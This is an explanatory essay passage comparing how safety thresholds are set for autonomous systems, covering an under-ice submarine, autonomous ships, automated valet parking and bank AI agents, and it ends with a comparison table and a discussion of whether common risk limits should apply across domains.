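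During the campaign in January 2009, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 kilometres in and returned damaged. It had also discovered a ridge on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it. Three of the centre's experts judged that the collision had had a 58 per cent chance of causing the loss of the vehicle. With the new faults included, the chance of surviving a distance of $x$ kilometres was

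$$S(x) = e^{-(x/3055)^{0.5716}}.$$

Because the exponent is less than 1, the risk per kilometre is highest at the start, so monitoring the first stretch helps. Brito and Griffiths estimated the risk at about 5 per cent for each of the two missions and 9 per cent for the two together, based on 100 kilometres under the ice and a monitoring distance of 48 kilometres. The director approved both missions, and they succeeded.

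These percentages match the formula's risk between kilometres 48 and 100, a distance of only 52 kilometres. If all 100 kilometres under the ice come after the monitored stretch, the same formula gives 8 per cent per mission and about 15 per cent for both missions. The director might still have accepted that risk, but the difference shows how much an estimate can depend on where the counting starts. We can't tell from the safe return which figure was closer, because even at 15 per cent the vehicle would usually have survived.

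The limit was also specific to one organisation and one team. Loh, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations*, criticise existing risk analyses for concentrating on technical aspects and neglecting organisational ones. With an inexperienced crew, Autosub3 might have a different chance of returning despite having the same fault history.

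### Ships

The international rules for preventing collisions at sea also require a vessel that must give way to keep "well clear", but they don't specify a distance. Ships in a harbour may pass within 100 metres of each other, while a captain on the open sea may want a mile or more. The 4,000-foot limit for drones would stop traffic in the harbour and might be too small on the open sea.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Under the timetable it agreed in 2025, the IMO was due to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026. It is due to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. The code sets goals for ship designers to meet rather than a single numerical limit for all ships.

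Each ship needs its own operational envelope, which specifies the conditions the ship is designed for and who controls it. A small ferry might be allowed to cross a fjord autonomously in waves of up to 1 metre, but only under remote control in waves of 1 to 2 metres. If conditions exceed the envelope, the ferry could hold its position with its thrusters and wait. A loaded tanker in a narrow strait may not be able to do this, because it needs a long distance to stop and could drift aground. Its envelope would need a larger margin for failure, even if both ships used the same navigation software.

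Thieme and colleagues argue that international cargo ships particularly need common standards, because a ship must be able to berth at both ends of its voyage. A country that has not adopted an IMO recommendation may refuse a ship built to it. Countries therefore have good reason to agree on what an operational envelope must contain and how to check it, but a sheltered port and an exposed one could still set different wind limits.

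### Car parks

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a defined area, travelling between fixed hubs on a defined route, and automated valet parking. At first, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year in the EU. In March 2026 the European Commission added requirements specific to valet parking so that it could lift the cap for that use. ERTICO (2026), a partnership that promotes intelligent transport, reports that the new rules took effect on 24 March.

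The car park rules are stricter than the rules for open roads in one respect. On the road, a vehicle's duty to avoid crossing or cutting-in road users has limits, such as the 15 km/h for cyclists, but in a car park it must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. Low speed makes this more realistic. The car in the fog example, which needed 43 metres to stop from 60 km/h, would need about 13 metres from the car park maximum of 30 km/h and 2.4 metres from 10 km/h. If a child might step out 1 metre in front of it, the car can go no faster than about 5 km/h.

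The tests also depend on the car park, because the manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit its ODD. In these scenarios, an object may be behind a bend, at the top of a ramp or just beyond the bottom of one. A car that passed the tests for a flat car park would have no results for ramps.

The test object can also vary, because the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Two manufacturers could therefore pass the same test with objects of different sizes. The approval authority sets the pass-fail criteria and can require more scenarios, so it could insist on a smaller object, but the definition is based on what the system can do rather than on who might be in the car park.

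### Software agents in finance

An AI agent at a bank can do harm without moving at all, for example by sending money to the wrong account. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose borrowing the idea of an ODD from cars. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks. Each deployed agent would have a profile with a claim that testers can try to refute. The claim has four parts:

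- **Autonomy tier:** how much the agent does by itself, from T0 (suggestions only) to T4 (no approval at the time of the action).
- **Operational design domain:** the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction, and the cost of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases.
- **Action classes:** what the agent may and may not do. The 12 classes run roughly from reading data to creating other agents, and moving funds counts as irreversible.
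- **Control envelope:** the restrictions around the agent, such as spending caps, limited credentials and human approval.

The bank fixes a set of pass-or-fail floors before testing, and one failed safety floor blocks the profile even if the agent's average performance is high. The draft prescribes no common value for these floors. A floor that is adequate for one job can be far too low for another. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 99.5 per cent of them right. If it sorts expense claims and each of the 50 errors costs €2 to correct, it loses €100 a day. If it releases payments and each error sends out an average of €5,000 that nobody can recover, it loses €250,000 a day.

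The fallback depends on the tier. At T2 a person approves every important action, at T3 a person takes over when the agent asks, and at T4 the software must reach a tested safe state. Hsu and colleagues would check whether people actually perform the role assigned to them on paper. If the logs of a T2 agent show that staff approve everything without looking, testers should treat it as T3. Testers could check for this by inserting wrong but harmless proposals and counting how many the staff catch.

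A profile normally becomes void when the bank expands the agent to a new domain, gives it more consequential actions or removes a critical control. A market research agent should therefore refuse if asked to handle margin calls, which are demands that investors post more collateral. Task-based certification works the same way.

The draft also includes an optional shared benchmark, in which an independent assessor runs different banks' agents through the same hidden scenarios. This makes the scores comparable, but Hsu and colleagues warn of "transfer uncertainty", because the benchmark's data, tools and permissions differ from those of any real bank. A high score would help a bank choose which agent to test, but it wouldn't replace tests on the bank's own systems.

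### The limits compared

| Mission | At risk | Fallback | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drone away from airports | People in other aircraft | Change course or height | 4,000 ft, 450 ft and 35 s | Collision risk and fit with existing warning systems |
| Large drone near an airport | People in other aircraft | Turn away or abandon the landing | 1,500 ft and 450 ft (proposed) | Traffic patterns and pilot trials |
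| Small drone | People in low-flying aircraft | Descend or land | 2,000 ft and 250 ft (proposed) | Simulated encounters |
| Drone over people | People below and in other aircraft | Parachute or emergency landing | Assurance level I to VI | Target death rate, population and air traffic |
| Rocket | The public near its path | Destroy the rocket | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches | Three earlier limits combined |
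| Submarine under ice | The vehicle and its data | Return to open water | 10–23% risk of loss per set of missions | Costs and the owner's judgement |
| Autonomous ship | Other vessels, cargo and the sea | Hold position, anchor or remote control | The ship's own operational envelope | Risk assessment of the ship and its route |
| Valet parking | Pedestrians and other cars | Stop | 30 km/h and no collisions in its path | Low speed and the authority's criteria |
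| Financial agent | Customers' money and markets | A person or a tested safe state | The deployment's own floors | The bank's choice before testing |

### What carries over

The method carries over best. SORA, the launch rule and the Autosub studies all estimate how often something goes wrong and how much harm follows, then compare the result with an accepted level. Hsu and colleagues think their framework could also work outside finance, but say experts in each field would have to rewrite the details, especially the ODD.

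A unit of risk carries over only between missions with similar harms and exposure. NASA could compare a 2,000-foot limit with a 2,200-foot one because both had the same chance of leading to the same kind of near collision. Deaths per hour are useful for comparing buses with taxis, but they don't measure the loss of a submarine, and they distort the risk of a rocket that flies for a few minutes.

A safety argument can keep its structure while much of the evidence changes. The Autosub team used one list of faults for all four environments and asked for new probabilities for each. Reusing the list saved a lot of work, but a list from open water may omit faults that occur only under ice, such as a navigation error caused by following the underside of the ice.

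Thresholds generally don't carry over from one mission to another, though individual limits within them may. For large drones, the vertical limit stayed at 450 feet in three settings (far from airports, near airports and around aircraft without transponders), while the horizontal and time limits changed. The vertical layout of the traffic was apparently similar enough for the same limit to work in all three. A requirement to land a helicopter within two metres of a point might suit two landing pads of the same size, but not a smaller pad on a moving ship. Engineers who want to reuse a threshold therefore need to know what it depends on, which is difficult if nobody recorded how it was chosen.

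### The case for common thresholds

The strongest reason for common thresholds is that a death matters equally whether a car, a drone or a rocket causes it. Separate limits can also hide how risks add up. A person living near a launch site could face a risk of 1 in a million from each launch. With 100 launches a year, the annual risk would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the 1 in 100,000 allowed under minimum endogenous mortality. A regulator who looked at one launch at a time would miss this total. The comparison isn't exact, because the launch figure includes serious injuries as well as deaths.

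Common limits would also make it harder for companies to choose the category with the loosest limit. If delivery robots had a looser limit on pavements than on roads, a manufacturer might classify a fast robot as a pavement vehicle. Manufacturers could also design and test for one target instead of a different one in each country or industry.

Opponents reply that people accept different risks for different benefits, and that some missions have no alternative. A drone carrying a defibrillator might reasonably fly over a crowd in weather that should ground one delivering pizza. Thieme and colleagues conclude that there is no single answer to how safe an autonomous system should be, because tolerance for risk depends on regulation, public trust and the risk of the human-operated system it replaces. They also note that an autonomous system could have fewer everyday accidents but a greater potential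 for catastrophe, which a common average would not show.

A common limit on the yearly risk to any one person from all autonomous systems together seems easier to defend than a common distance or failure rate. It would protect people who live both beneath a drone route and beside a launch site, and each industry could still set its own operating limits. Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Risk-Based Approach* reports that a US advisory committee proposed a step in this direction for aviation, replacing "well clear", defined as a fixed volume of airspace, with "adequate separation", defined as an acceptable collision risk for the airspace concerned. Under a common limit, someone would still have to divide the total allowed risk among companies, and the first to arrive might use most of it.

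### What would settle the question

Researchers could test whether a threshold carries over by taking a limit from one mission, predicting the risk it would produce in several others, and measuring that risk without adjusting the limit. For the 2,200-foot separation limit, they could use recorded traffic from 20 regions to calculate how often a loss of well clear leads to a near collision in each one. One distance would be enough if the result stayed between 4 and 6 per cent, but if it ranged from 1 to 20 per cent, regulators should set the distance locally and keep only the risk level the same everywhere.

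Banks could do the same for software agents by testing each agent on a shared benchmark and then in ten different banks. If the agents that did best on the benchmark also made the fewest serious errors at the banks, a common pass mark would at least help banks reject poor agents. If the ranking changed from bank to bank, the benchmark would be of little use for approval.

Underwater operators would have to pool their records, since no single owner loses enough vehicles to check its risk estimates. If 200 missions each had a predicted 10 per cent risk of loss, about 20 vehicles should be lost. If 20 were lost but nearly all of them under ice, the estimates would be right on average but too low under ice and too high elsewhere. The operators would then need to correct the estimates for each environment before using them to approve another mission.
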